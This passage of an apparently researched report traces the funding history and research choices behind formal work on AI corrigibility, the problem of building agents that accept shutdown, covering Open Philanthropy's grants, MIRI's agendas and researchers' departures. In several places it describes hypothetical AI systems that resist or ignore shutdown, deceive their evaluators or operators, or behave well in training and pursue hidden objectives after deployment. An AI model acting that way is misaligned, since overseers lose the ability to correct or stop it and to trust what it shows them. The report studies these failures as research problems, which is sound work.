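- **Replaceability.** Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect the work, so Open Philanthropy's money could make an unusually large difference.
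- **Readiness for funding.** MIRI could expand if it had more money, whereas other safety research also demanded a lot of time from Open Philanthropy's staff.

He concluded that somebody should do enough of this research to find out whether he was wrong about it. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

In the essay, Dewey used corrigibility to show that AI researchers did not ignore everything MIRI proposed. He wrote that researchers and students at Russell's centre in Berkeley were publishing on value specification and error tolerance, particularly corrigibility, and that these topics had "consistently seemed more promising" to the advisors. So the experts whose scepticism kept MIRI from getting the larger grant in 2016 thought better of corrigibility than of the research they had reviewed.

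Part of Dewey's argument applies to the formal theory of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues described their agent by its utility functions, and if learned systems have nothing resembling a utility function, theorems about utility functions may not help. But corrigibility was easier to justify to a sceptic because it starts from a specific failure, an agent that resists shutdown. Dewey had trouble connecting highly reliable agent design to any particular failure.

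### Soares's reply and the four cases

Soares replied that Dewey's argument was a decent summary but overstated the danger of minor mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that seem small but make the resulting system very hard to align with its operators' intentions. He compared these to a decision from the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He did not expect software for advanced AI to be free of bugs, or think that anyone had to prove it safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the system would most likely just not work. The next most likely result was an obvious misalignment that its developers could recognise but not repair in time.

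He also disagreed about the lesson of AIXI. He thought it had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He saw better examples of useful theory in the work of Shannon and Turing and in Bayesian probability, which helps people understand machine learning methods even where nobody applies it exactly.

Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the research would address. In a passage that Rice and Manheim later quoted, Soares answered that it should help "in a gestalt way" with many of them. A better theory of counterfactual reasoning, for example, might make it easier to prevent deception and unstable goals without directly fixing either. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it gives a funder almost no way to check progress.

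Five years later, researchers still disagreed about how the work was supposed to make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, distinguished four cases for it:

- **Incidental utility.** The research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not other research matters more.
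- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can hope to align advanced AI while still confused about basic concepts such as agency. Becoming less confused would help even if it never led to an exact theory.
- **Precise specification.** The research could produce a theory exact enough for people to build at least one advanced system whose reasoning they understand.
- **Prediction.** The theory could be exact enough to predict roughly how any agent will behave, even one built by machine learning methods that nobody understands.

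Each case for the research is open to different objections. A sceptic about deconfusion can answer that other research also clears up confusion, or that an inexact theory is too far from real systems to help with them. Christiano seems to have objected to precise specification because he thought good reasoning is inherently messy, so no exact theory of it exists. Rice and Manheim understood Dewey to object that even an exact theory might not help anyone build safe AI. That objection applies equally to the prediction case, which Rice and Manheim could not find any MIRI researcher making.

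Their analysis suggests that Dewey and Soares were partly arguing about different things. Dewey asked whether a complete theory would apply to real systems, while Soares mainly defended the value of being less confused. Both could have been right, and neither position settles whether an agent can be built to accept shutdown.

### The grants after 2016

Three months after Dewey wrote that he was ambivalent about expanding MIRI, Open Philanthropy raised its annual funding for MIRI to two and a half times the previous level.

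| Award | Amount | Term | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | $500,000 | to signal limited support |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | $1,250,000 | about half of MIRI's expected budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | $1,326,250 | average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | $3,851,875 | average of a committee's votes |

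Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 largely because of one very positive review of logical induction, which no outsider had reviewed the year before. It described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had found no comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisors were still sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants since 2016, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

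According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant of $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in 2018–2020, and was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily.

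By 2019 Open Philanthropy had changed how it decided the size of grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from several organisations, met to discuss them and each divided a fixed budget among them. Members could also vote to save some of the money for later. Each grant was the average of the members' votes. Open Philanthropy adopted this method because it found it hard to judge how much to give each organisation. It also admitted that donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. It closed the committee in February 2022.

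Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that its view of the pros and cons of supporting MIRI was similar to the one it had published before. It repeated this in 2020, when the annual rate of funding almost tripled. It therefore published no change of mind about the research to explain the later increases, which followed from the committee's votes. The individual members' reasons are not public.

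The 2019 grant added to the one from 2017. If Open Philanthropy paid both in equal yearly parts, MIRI received about $2.58 million a year while the two overlapped.

MIRI (2020) gives $4.38 million a year as its support from Open Philanthropy for 2020 and 2021. This is half the sum of the $7.7 million 2020 grant and about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant. The $1.06 million was supposed to be the second half of the 2019 grant, but half of that grant's $2,652,500 total is about $1.33 million. The likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy added money to the grant in November 2019. If MIRI was counting half of the original award, that award was about $2.12 million and the addition about $530,000. MIRI left out the third year of the 2017 grant, probably because it had already received that money.

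If MIRI received the new grant in two equal parts, it got about $4.9 million in 2020 and $3.9 million in 2021. MIRI (2020) reported the average, $4.38 million, as Open Philanthropy's support for 2020. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, so Open Philanthropy was paying for about 59 per cent of its work. That share was up from about a quarter in 2016 and above Open Philanthropy's usual limit of one half.

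Open Philanthropy's main donors provided $6,243,750 of the 2020 grant through Good Ventures. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him and found the money elsewhere, so MIRI still received the full amount.

The four grants add up to $14,606,250. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people retrain for work on AI risk, bringing the total to $14,756,250. This matches the EA Forum's total up to July 2022, so any further grant between 2020 and then is unlikely. The total excludes $100,000 and $50,000 that Open Philanthropy sent through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project that studies strategic questions about AI.

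### Whether Open Philanthropy starved corrigibility research

The grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020 were for general support, so MIRI's leaders could have spent any part of them on the shutdown problem. The first grant also allowed this, since MIRI described its purpose as studying the questions in its two research agendas, and the older agenda included corrigibility. Open Philanthropy's yearly support grew almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020. MIRI helped to pay for Carey's paper on corrigibility in 2017, before the period the first large grant was meant to cover. For the well-funded years that followed, MIRI has no confirmed entry in the count. If lack of money had been holding the work back, one would expect more of it after the funding grew.

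Only Open Philanthropy's 2016 refusal could have directly reduced funding for corrigibility research. Four to six more researchers would have been a large addition to MIRI, and even one could have made a difference in a field with so few authors. But the loss was short-lived. MIRI would have received $3 million over two years under the option that Open Philanthropy refused. Instead it received $500,000 for the first year and then $1.25 million a year, about $1.25 million less over the two years. It also had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve at the time of the review, more than it spent in a year.

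It is also unlikely that many of the extra researchers would have worked on corrigibility. MIRI had sent the reviewers five results on highly reliable agent design as its best recent work, and most of its agenda was on that subject. When MIRI could later afford to hire, its published work on the shutdown problem did not recover. The refusal may have delayed a paper or two, but it can't explain five years in which MIRI published almost nothing on corrigibility.

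### Influence without money

Open Philanthropy's published review could still have discouraged work on corrigibility. Its advisors had examined only highly reliable agent design, but its verdict covered the "Agent Foundations research agenda" as a whole. A student who read it in 2016 could easily have concluded that experts had also considered corrigibility and found it unpromising. Dewey corrected that impression ten months later, but only in one sentence of a long essay about something else. The field depended on a handful of people, so a few such misunderstandings would have been enough to make a difference. However, there is no direct evidence that anyone stopped working on corrigibility because of the review.

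Open Philanthropy said it was writing at length because donors and potential donors would want a frank assessment. With four days left in its next fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which it estimated at 35 to 60 per cent of what past fundraisers had led it to expect. Its 2016 income from everyone except Open Philanthropy stood at about $1.02 million, when it had planned on $1.6–2 million. The shortfall at that point, before the year had ended, was larger than Open Philanthropy's entire grant.

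The criticism may have put donors off, but MIRI also worried that donors were leaving its funding to Open Philanthropy, in which case the grant itself would have reduced donations. Some donors read the review and were not deterred. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, a first-time donor somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's assessment but gave anyway, partly because MIRI seemed to be putting more effort into explaining its research. Whatever the cause of the bad fundraiser, Open Philanthropy's later grants more than made up for it.

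MIRI's reputation may have mattered more to researchers than to donors. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the problem of giving AI the right goals. Others were reluctant to work on AI risk because they feared being associated with MIRI. MIRI had named the problem of corrigibility, so researchers could have avoided it for the same reason. But researchers at DeepMind and Berkeley published on it in 2016, which suggests the association did not put off everyone who was interested.

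The advisors' research tastes are a more convincing explanation of how Open Philanthropy might have discouraged formal corrigibility research. In a review of *Inductive Coherence* that Soares reproduced, one advisor described the kind of work they expected to be good, in which researchers had found that a popular learning algorithm was systematically too optimistic, designed a version that corrected the error and shown that it improved modern systems. All four advisors had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on safety problems in machine learning, and MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work related to it. Open Philanthropy believed that safety research was likely to be most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning. A young researcher who wanted its support therefore had a good reason to choose experiments over theorems, even on a topic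 that the advisors liked. This could have kept people out of formal corrigibility theory even if no grant-maker had a low opinion of corrigibility.

Open Philanthropy's preferences had little visible effect at MIRI. It had written in 2016 that it might rate research under the machine learning agenda more highly. In 2017 MIRI's leaders instead began new research of their own. Soares was most excited by the part that sought foundations for AI that did not depend on the usual methods of machine learning. Open Philanthropy more than tripled its yearly support during that work. MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the project had largely failed.

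## Where Open Philanthropy's other safety money went

Open Philanthropy wanted safety research to stay close to current machine learning, and it spent about five times as much on the technical grants below as on MIRI. For most of the period it applied that preference loosely, giving large sums to institutions and people who then chose their own problems. Only the last programme in the table required recipients to use a particular method.

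| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, launch | August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | to establish AI safety as an academic field |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 over three years | a partnership and a seat on the board |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | larger reserves and new staff |
| AI Fellowship, five yearly classes | 2018–2022 | about $8,710,000 | to support promising doctoral students and form a community |
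| Center for Human-Compatible AI, supplement | 2019 | $200,000 over two years | graduate and postdoctoral research |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years | more research and student training |
| Alignment projects on deep learning | April 2022 | $16,604,737 | research on trained systems |

### OpenAI and Berkeley

OpenAI received $10 million a year, twenty times MIRI's grant for 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI, then a non-profit, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for high-quality basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research (work on getting AI systems to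 do what their designers intend).

Open Philanthropy thought this would achieve more than supporting "any particular line of research". It cared most about what would happen if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and in that case it expected OpenAI to matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The same scenario had counted against MIRI in the 2016 review, so one forecast arguably decided both grants.

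The two decisions also involved some of the same people. Amodei and Christiano, who had helped assess MIRI, were researchers at OpenAI by the time of the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that they shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. A small group therefore had a lot of influence over which research the largest funder considered promising.

Russell's centre at Berkeley was a more likely place for corrigibility research. Open Philanthropy's main argument for the grant, in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, was that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that was already committed. He didn't plan to open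 a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

The grant page lists topics that the centre "may focus on", such as learning values from human behaviour, handling loosely defined terms like "health", and the properties of an ideal value system. Shutdown is not on the list, but the centre's researchers did work on it. Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* includes machines that can override their own off-switch among the subjects the centre has studied, and in 2017 Dewey mentioned its publications on corrigibility.

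The Berkeley grant almost certainly paid for some corrigibility research, though no public record ties it to a particular paper in the count. *The Off-Switch Game* came out only a few months after the award, and Russell's other grants could have paid for it. Berkeley's later record resembles MIRI's. Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support when it renewed the grant, yet Berkeley appears only once in the count after 2017, as one of two institutions behind Turner's theorem.

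The Future of Humanity Institute is a similar case on a smaller scale. It employed Armstrong, the most prolific author in the early part of the count, and Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it general support that could in principle have funded more of his work on indifference. However, part of that money was for biosecurity, and the grant's stated purpose doesn't show how much reached technical AI research.

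### The AI Fellowship

The fellowship gave Open Philanthropy a more direct influence on newcomers. It chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*) and eight from more than 175 the following year. Over five years it supported 40 people at an average of about $218,000 each, although it noted that the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of some of the 2022 fellows.

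Applicants could read how the funder thought about the problem. In its guidance for the fellowship, Open Philanthropy imagined that people would build very powerful AI with today's most common methods, asked how those methods might fail to produce a system that does what its designers intend, and looked for research that would reduce the danger. It grouped the most promising topics under three headings:

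- **Reward learning.** A system learns a complicated goal from people instead of receiving a formula that may leave out something important.
- **Reliability.** A system keeps behaving well in situations unlike those in its training, including ones that somebody has designed to fool it.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers learn to inspect what goes on inside a trained system.

An applicant working on the shutdown problem would have had to argue for its relevance, because this reasoning starts from learned systems, while Soares and colleagues had started from utility functions. But the guidance did not exclude such applicants. It encouraged applications on unlisted topics, warned that its reading list leaned towards recent deep learning papers, and named MIRI among the groups working on alignment.

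Open Philanthropy did fund mathematical work. In its first two classes of AI fellows, Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make learning systems provably reliable, Lydia Liu worked on theoretical foundations for reliable algorithms, and Noam Brown applied game theory to poker. They worked on machine learning theory or game theory, which were established academic fields, whereas formal corrigibility theory had no such field behind it and its papers were about agents that nobody knew how to build.

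Smitha Milli, another of the 2019 fellows, had already worked on a related subject as lead author of *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, published in 2017. By 2019 her stated interests were how to infer what users want when they behave irrationally, and how to make good decisions when people adapt their behaviour to the system. She could have used Open Philanthropy's funding to return to obedience and shutdown, but her interests had apparently already changed.

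### The 2021 request for proposals

In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced a competition for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, for up to $1 million over at most two years. Beckstead and Bergal set out the thinking behind it, with the caution that their account of the risks might not represent the whole organisation. They assumed that advanced AI would consist of large neural networks and that people would train these partly by rewarding good behaviour. They worried about four ways in which this could go wrong:

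- **Inadequate feedback.** The system's behaviour has consequences that are too complicated or slow for people to judge.
- **Deceiving evaluators.** A system with bad goals learns to look good to the people who reward it.
- **Competent misgeneralisation.** The system behaves well in training, but in new situations it skilfully pursues the wrong objective.
- **Deceptive misgeneralisation.** The system behaves well in training so that people will deploy it, and pursues its real objective afterwards.

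Proposals had to fit one of four research directions. The first was to measure these risks and forecast how they would change as systems improved. The others were to help people give better feedback on difficult tasks, to understand the inner workings of neural networks, and to build systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe. When Open Philanthropy posted a draft for comment, it said it was unlikely to add or remove directions at that stage.

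Applicants had to write two to five pages explaining what the project would do (including any planned experiments), what people would learn if it went well, and how that would help to prevent the failures above or otherwise reduce the chance of power-seeking AI taking control from humanity. Beckstead and Bergal wanted most of the space spent on the first two questions, but said they would examine the third answer critically. The deadline was January 10, 2022, with a first selection by late February. Applicants who passed it might then face more questions or an interview, and final decisions were expected by late March.

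Carey's paper on robots that ignore shutdown orders would have fitted none of the competition's four directions if he had submitted it as a project, because its robot is a few lines of algebra, with no network to train or inspect. He would have had a good answer on impact, since this is clearly the kind of failure the funder feared. Holtman's factory agent would not have fitted either, because it plans perfectly from a known model of the world and the competition was for systems that learn.

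A theorem could have qualified for funding as part of an empirical project. For example, an applicant studying how to measure risk might have trained networks of increasing size in a setting with an off-switch and checked whether the larger ones were more likely to learn to avoid it. Turner's theorem or the analysis by Langlois and Everitt could have supplied the prediction to test. The honesty direction also invited work on definitions and concepts, as long as machine learning researchers could use them. The 2015 paper requires a corrigible agent not to deceive its programmers, so Open Philanthropy was offering money for one part of corrigibility, though not for the formal approach to it.

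The awards followed the announced directions closely. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, including eight for truthful and honest AI, seven for human feedback and six for interpretability. Only two are for measuring risks, where a study of shutdown would have fitted best, and one is under "other". The page does not describe individual projects, so one of them may have touched on shutdown. If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000.

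The original total was lower, at $14,459,002. The earlier list, in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, also included four people with no institution beside their names. Applicants therefore didn't need a university post to win an award, so Holtman could have competed as an independent researcher, though he would have had to change his method.

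### How much went to theory

To estimate the split between theory and experiment, this report classes each general support grant by the recipient's main activity. MIRI counts as theory, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that experiments on language models, counts as experiment. A grant is ambiguous if the recipient did both or could choose between them later. The grants to OpenAI, the Berkeley centre and the Future of Humanity Institute are ambiguous, as is the fellowship.

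The grants in the table and MIRI's $14.6 million of general support total about $90 million. By this rule, 16 per cent of that was for theory, 19 per cent was for experiment and 65 per cent was ambiguous. The experimental share is too low, because these figures leave out Redwood and many smaller university grants. The theory share is probably too high, since MIRI was free to spend its money on other things. The size of the ambiguous share is more reliable, and the OpenAI grant alone accounts for a third of the $90 million.

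The records are clearer for 2022, when Open Philanthropy awarded about $72 million for reducing risks from AI. Roughly $45 million of this was for technical research and the training of technical researchers. Of that $45 million, about $29 million, or 64 per cent, was for experiments, mostly through the deep learning awards at their original value and $10.7 million for Redwood. The other $16 million was ambiguous, going largely to training programmes and to general support for organisations with several kinds of work. No grant was clearly for theory alone. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that did both theory and testing, received about $1.5 million. Even if all of that is counted as theory, theory's share of the $45 million was only about 3 per cent.

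So Open Philanthropy had moved from funding with few conditions towards funding for experiments. But the change was most noticeable in 2022, four years after the quiet period began.

### The rest of the field

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) shows how much Open Philanthropy's choices mattered. It includes earlier estimates that the field spent about $9 million in 2017 and that effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. It also includes an estimate of $10–50 million for work on AI risk in 2020. These estimates are not a consistent series. For example, the 2017 figure cannot include a full year of the OpenAI grant, because that would be $10 million.

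McAleese's own figures for 2022 come from the funders' grant records:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2022 | Median AI safety grant, all years to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $73 million | $265,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $7 million | $216,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $5 million | $23,000 (all its grants) |

The FTX Future Fund added an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. Excluding that money, Open Philanthropy provided about 86 per cent of the funding from these major funds. McAleese counted each grant in full when the funder awarded it, so a single five-year award can raise the total for one year and leave later totals lower. His 2022 total for the Long-Term Future Fund also looks high, because it is about two thirds of his estimate of the fund's all-time spending on AI safety.

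The Long-Term Future Fund was the most obvious place for a corrigibility theorist with no institution to apply. It made small grants to individuals for independent research, retraining and career changes, and accepted 19 per cent of proposals in one 2021 round and 54 per cent in another. A median grant would pay for only a few months of work, but that was enough to write up a result or try out an idea, and proving theorems didn't require a computing cluster. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 per cent of the fund's income in 2022, and roughly half came from direct donations.

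The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder was Tallinn, made larger grants, but usually to organisations. In 2022 it gave $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center and $425,000 to a research group on alignment in complex systems. Its median AI safety grant was only $100,000, according to McAleese's January 2025 update, so it also funded smaller projects. None of McAleese's examples from either fund is for formal corrigibility research, but he gives only a handful, so there may well have been some such grants.

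Open Philanthropy also funded safety work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that assists university researchers. It gave the initiative $705,000 over two years for its work with Russell's centre, including a year's support for machine learning researchers on the initiative's own staff. A theorist would have got this money by joining a group whose leaders wanted their work done.

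### Whether the money moved people

A doctoral student in 2021 might have found the shutdown problem and interpretability equally interesting. If she chose interpretability, she could apply for a fellowship that listed her topic, join a professor with an award of several hundred thousand dollars, and later compete for up to $1 million herself. If she chose the shutdown problem, she could apply for the same fellowship with a harder case to make, or ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a sum closer to $23,000. Interpretability also offered a clearer path to colleagues, supervisors and a job, which she could have noticed even if she didn't care about money. If many students were in her position, Open Philanthropy's portfolio drew newcomers away from theory.

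Open Philanthropy may also have been paying for what good applicants already wanted to do. The fellows were machine learning researchers when they applied, and were free to change direction afterwards. Open Philanthropy even paid MIRI to retrain programmers for work on AI risk, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to steer newcomers away from that work. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know how many people proposed formal corrigibility projects and were refused, but the award pages list only the winners.

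Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on *The Off-Switch Game*, seems to have left corrigibility research before Open Philanthropy funded him. By 2022 he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with Open Philanthropy funding under truthful and honest AI. The competition may have encouraged him to choose that subject, but his last entry in the count is from 2016, five years before Open Philanthropy offered him the money. Milli's interests had also apparently moved on before she won her fellowship.

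The dates are a broader problem for the first explanation. Open Philanthropy had made its preferences known by 2017, and these could have influenced people from then on, but its fellowship still accepted theorists and its largest grants left the topic open. The deep learning awards gave new students a much stronger reason to choose experiments, but they came in April 2022, too late to explain the missing papers of 2018 to 2021.

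## Why MIRI's researchers set the problem aside

In August 2016 MIRI planned to do more work on corrigibility. It announced that a new programme under the researcher Jessica Taylor would take up about half of its research effort (MIRI 2016). The programme gave much higher priority to error tolerance, the part of agent foundations that includes corrigibility. Within a year Taylor had stopped working on it and left MIRI. Her stated reasons were mainly about how hard the problems were, and she stopped before Open Philanthropy made the first of its large grants.

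### The eighth problem

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, their 2016 agenda for the programme, assumed that very capable AI would resemble the machine learning systems of the time. A participant in the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called this a relatively pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time left for alignment research and AI would be no more principled than deep learning. The agenda has eight problems:

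1. **Inductive ambiguity identification.** The system notices when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case.
2. **Robust human imitation.** It copies people who are doing difficult tasks.
3. **Informed oversight.** It helps a supervisor to judge its actions.
4. **Generalizable environmental goals.** It tries to put a sandwich in the room, and would not settle for fooling the camera that checks for one.
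5. **Conservative concepts.** It learns what a screwdriver is without counting freak examples, such as extremely tiny ones.
6. **Impact measures.** It achieves its goal with few side effects.
7. **Mild optimisation.** It stops once it has achieved the goal well enough.
8. **Averting instrumental incentives.** It lacks the usual reasons to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist shutdown.

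Taylor and colleagues described corrigibility as part of the eighth problem. They wanted a way to combine goals that would let people switch a system from one goal to another. The system should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, an incentive to keep the switch working, and reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. The 2015 design met the first condition only in simple cases and failed the other two, as the successor and coin toss examples show.

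They also hoped for a more general solution. A method that makes a system neutral about being switched off might also make it neutral about how much computing power it has, so one solution could remove many bad incentives at once, including some that nobody had foreseen.

Another idea was a system that knows it is flawed, and so wants to shut down as soon as it realises people are trying to shut it down. The obvious way to formalise this is to give the system a model of how it might be wrong, but that model may itself be wrong. Carey illustrated this danger a year later with a faulty robot that had no hypothesis in which its own formula was mistaken.

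Taylor and colleagues acknowledged these difficulties in the agenda. They wrote that existing methods left "much to be desired" but that further research on them was likely to be fruitful.

### Taylor's explanation

Taylor wrote a personal statement in 2017, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, explaining why she had stopped. It covers her work up to April of that year (she gives the year as 2016, evidently by mistake), and a forum post of October 10 links to it.

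She had made the most concrete attempt on the first problem, inductive ambiguity, with Carey's help. Looking back, she thought this line of work was probably a dead end. She was not sure that anyone could even state the fourth problem, environmental goals, mathematically. She and others had thought about many of the remaining problems and understood them slightly better, but still only vaguely, and had made no concrete progress towards solutions. She did not discuss the eighth problem separately.

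Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. Typically, she included a problem because a flawed method already existed and, for some vague reason, a better one seemed possible. In logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, by contrast, researchers had strong intuitions that a solution existed before they found one. She now thought such intuitions were a better guide to what to work on.

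She gave other reasons too. She preferred theory to experiment, but most of these problems did not suit pure theory because it was unclear what would count as a solution. She had also come to believe that several essential problems in AI safety were philosophically hard. When she tried to imagine a satisfying proof, she could not say what its premises or conclusion would be. She thought researchers would need new concepts before they could pick the right problems to formalise.

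Taylor's diagnosis only partly fits corrigibility. The agenda's argument for the eighth problem matches her description, since it cites flaws in methods and the hope that better ones exist. But Soares and colleagues had stated the shutdown problem mathematically, with requirements precise enough for Holtman to test a design against them. Her diagnosis is therefore a better explanation of why the programme stalled than of why MIRI did not continue with one of its better-defined problems.

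MIRI had also not tried very hard. Taylor was officially the programme's leader, but she wrote that she had mostly done other things:

- in September 2016, logical induction;
- in November and December, the reasons why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed;
- in early 2017, whether certain ideal methods of reasoning could give rise to hostile subsystems;
- until April, strategy and how groups of people form beliefs.

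She thought this was mostly the right use of her time, though it made the official account of the programme somewhat misleading. MIRI had planned to devote half its research effort to the agenda, but the person in charge kept finding work that seemed more promising.

Taylor mentions money only once in her statement. She had originally seen it as an advantage of the agenda that outsiders could understand the research, which can bring researchers money and prestige, but she now gave this less weight. So any financial incentive she felt was to stay with the programme. The same was true of MIRI, because Open Philanthropy had written that good results from MIRI's machine learning research might persuade it to continue its support.

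### Departures and unspent money

Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left by late July 2017, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). LaVictoire had been MIRI's partner in the Berkeley grant for corrigibility alone, and was one of the five people Soares had expected to make progress on error tolerance and value specification. MIRI hired four full-time researchers around this time, but it had expected two of them, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, to work on topics such as logical uncertainty and decision theory. The same newsletter announced MIRI's largest donation to date, $1.01 million.

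MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) provides the clearest evidence against a shortage of money. MIRI had expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. The largest difference from its budget arose because the researchers on Taylor's agenda had moved to other projects, on good terms. MIRI did not use all the money it had set aside for this research, and it raised $5,849,500 that year.

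In the same review, MIRI said it still thought the agenda's problems were highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, repeated this in the summer of 2020 in the discussion of the EA Forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Another participant had written that MIRI never did much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. Bensinger agreed and added that his colleagues still looked at the problems periodically but mostly had not found them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

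Bensinger cites both staff departures and MIRI's judgement of the problems. The judgement probably mattered more. Taylor had made little progress before she left, and MIRI could afford to replace her, which might have kept the agenda going, but it chose to hire for other work.

MIRI's forecasts about AI support this reading. In April 2017, its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, which also made it more likely to share features with existing machine learning. Both conclusions were reasons to invest more in Taylor's agenda, which was meant for that situation. MIRI reduced its work on the agenda anyway, so its leaders must have had another reason. They said they doubted they could solve the problems.

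### New foundations for optimisation

In April 2017 MIRI also announced that it would explore some new and very preliminary research directions, and would keep the work private for most of the year. Nate Soares (2018) described the resulting research in *2018 Update*. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system whose reasoning nobody understands. MIRI wanted to find entirely different low-level foundations for optimisation that would be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect the results to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency.

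MIRI also aimed to find parts of cognition that people could inspect and understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into a computational environment. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, the branch of logic that underlies such languages.

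Corrigibility is not among these themes. Soares listed it among MIRI's past contributions, as a problem that MIRI had been early to state. The planned experiments may have included one on shutdown, but MIRI kept the technical details private. Soares also wrote that some of his colleagues hoped the research would eventually help with the whole list of basic alignment problems, so corrigibility may have been one of its distant goals.

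Soares's argument for starting with foundations gives a plausible reason for postponing the shutdown problem, although he did not apply it to corrigibility himself. He thought the existing concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" an optimiser were too confused to support precise work, and that he could not explain them himself without risking nonsense. The 2015 paper relied on such concepts when it described its agent using utility functions. Anyone who shared his doubts would want to replace the concepts before writing another theorem about the shutdown button. Taylor had reached a similar conclusion about several other problems, and MIRI had suggested in its review of 2015 that corrigibility might have to wait for advances elsewhere.

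The new research grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, three of the four people who wrote the original corrigibility paper. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier, around 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave MIRI any money directly. So the researchers who had defined the shutdown problem were already interested in the alternative before MIRI received its large grants.

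### Where corrigibility went in 2018

MIRI did not strike corrigibility off its list of problems. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, one of its researchers, divided the public side of its work into five categories:

- **Embedded world-models** are about how an agent can model a large world of which it is itself a part.
- **Decision theory** is about how an agent should work out the consequences of decisions it might make.
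- **Robust delegation** is about building a very capable agent that one can trust with a task.
- **Subsystem alignment** is about preventing parts of a system from pursuing aims of their own.
- **Other** covers everything else, including any progress on Taylor's agenda that had little connection with agent foundations.

Garrabrant listed corrigibility among the central problems of robust delegation, alongside value learning, informed oversight and Vingean reflection. He recommended the 2015 paper as an introduction to the category. But neither of his two examples of recent work in that category was about shutdown. One was on how a measure of success can stop being reliable when an agent optimises for it, and the other on how to make a system's goals refer dependably to what people value.

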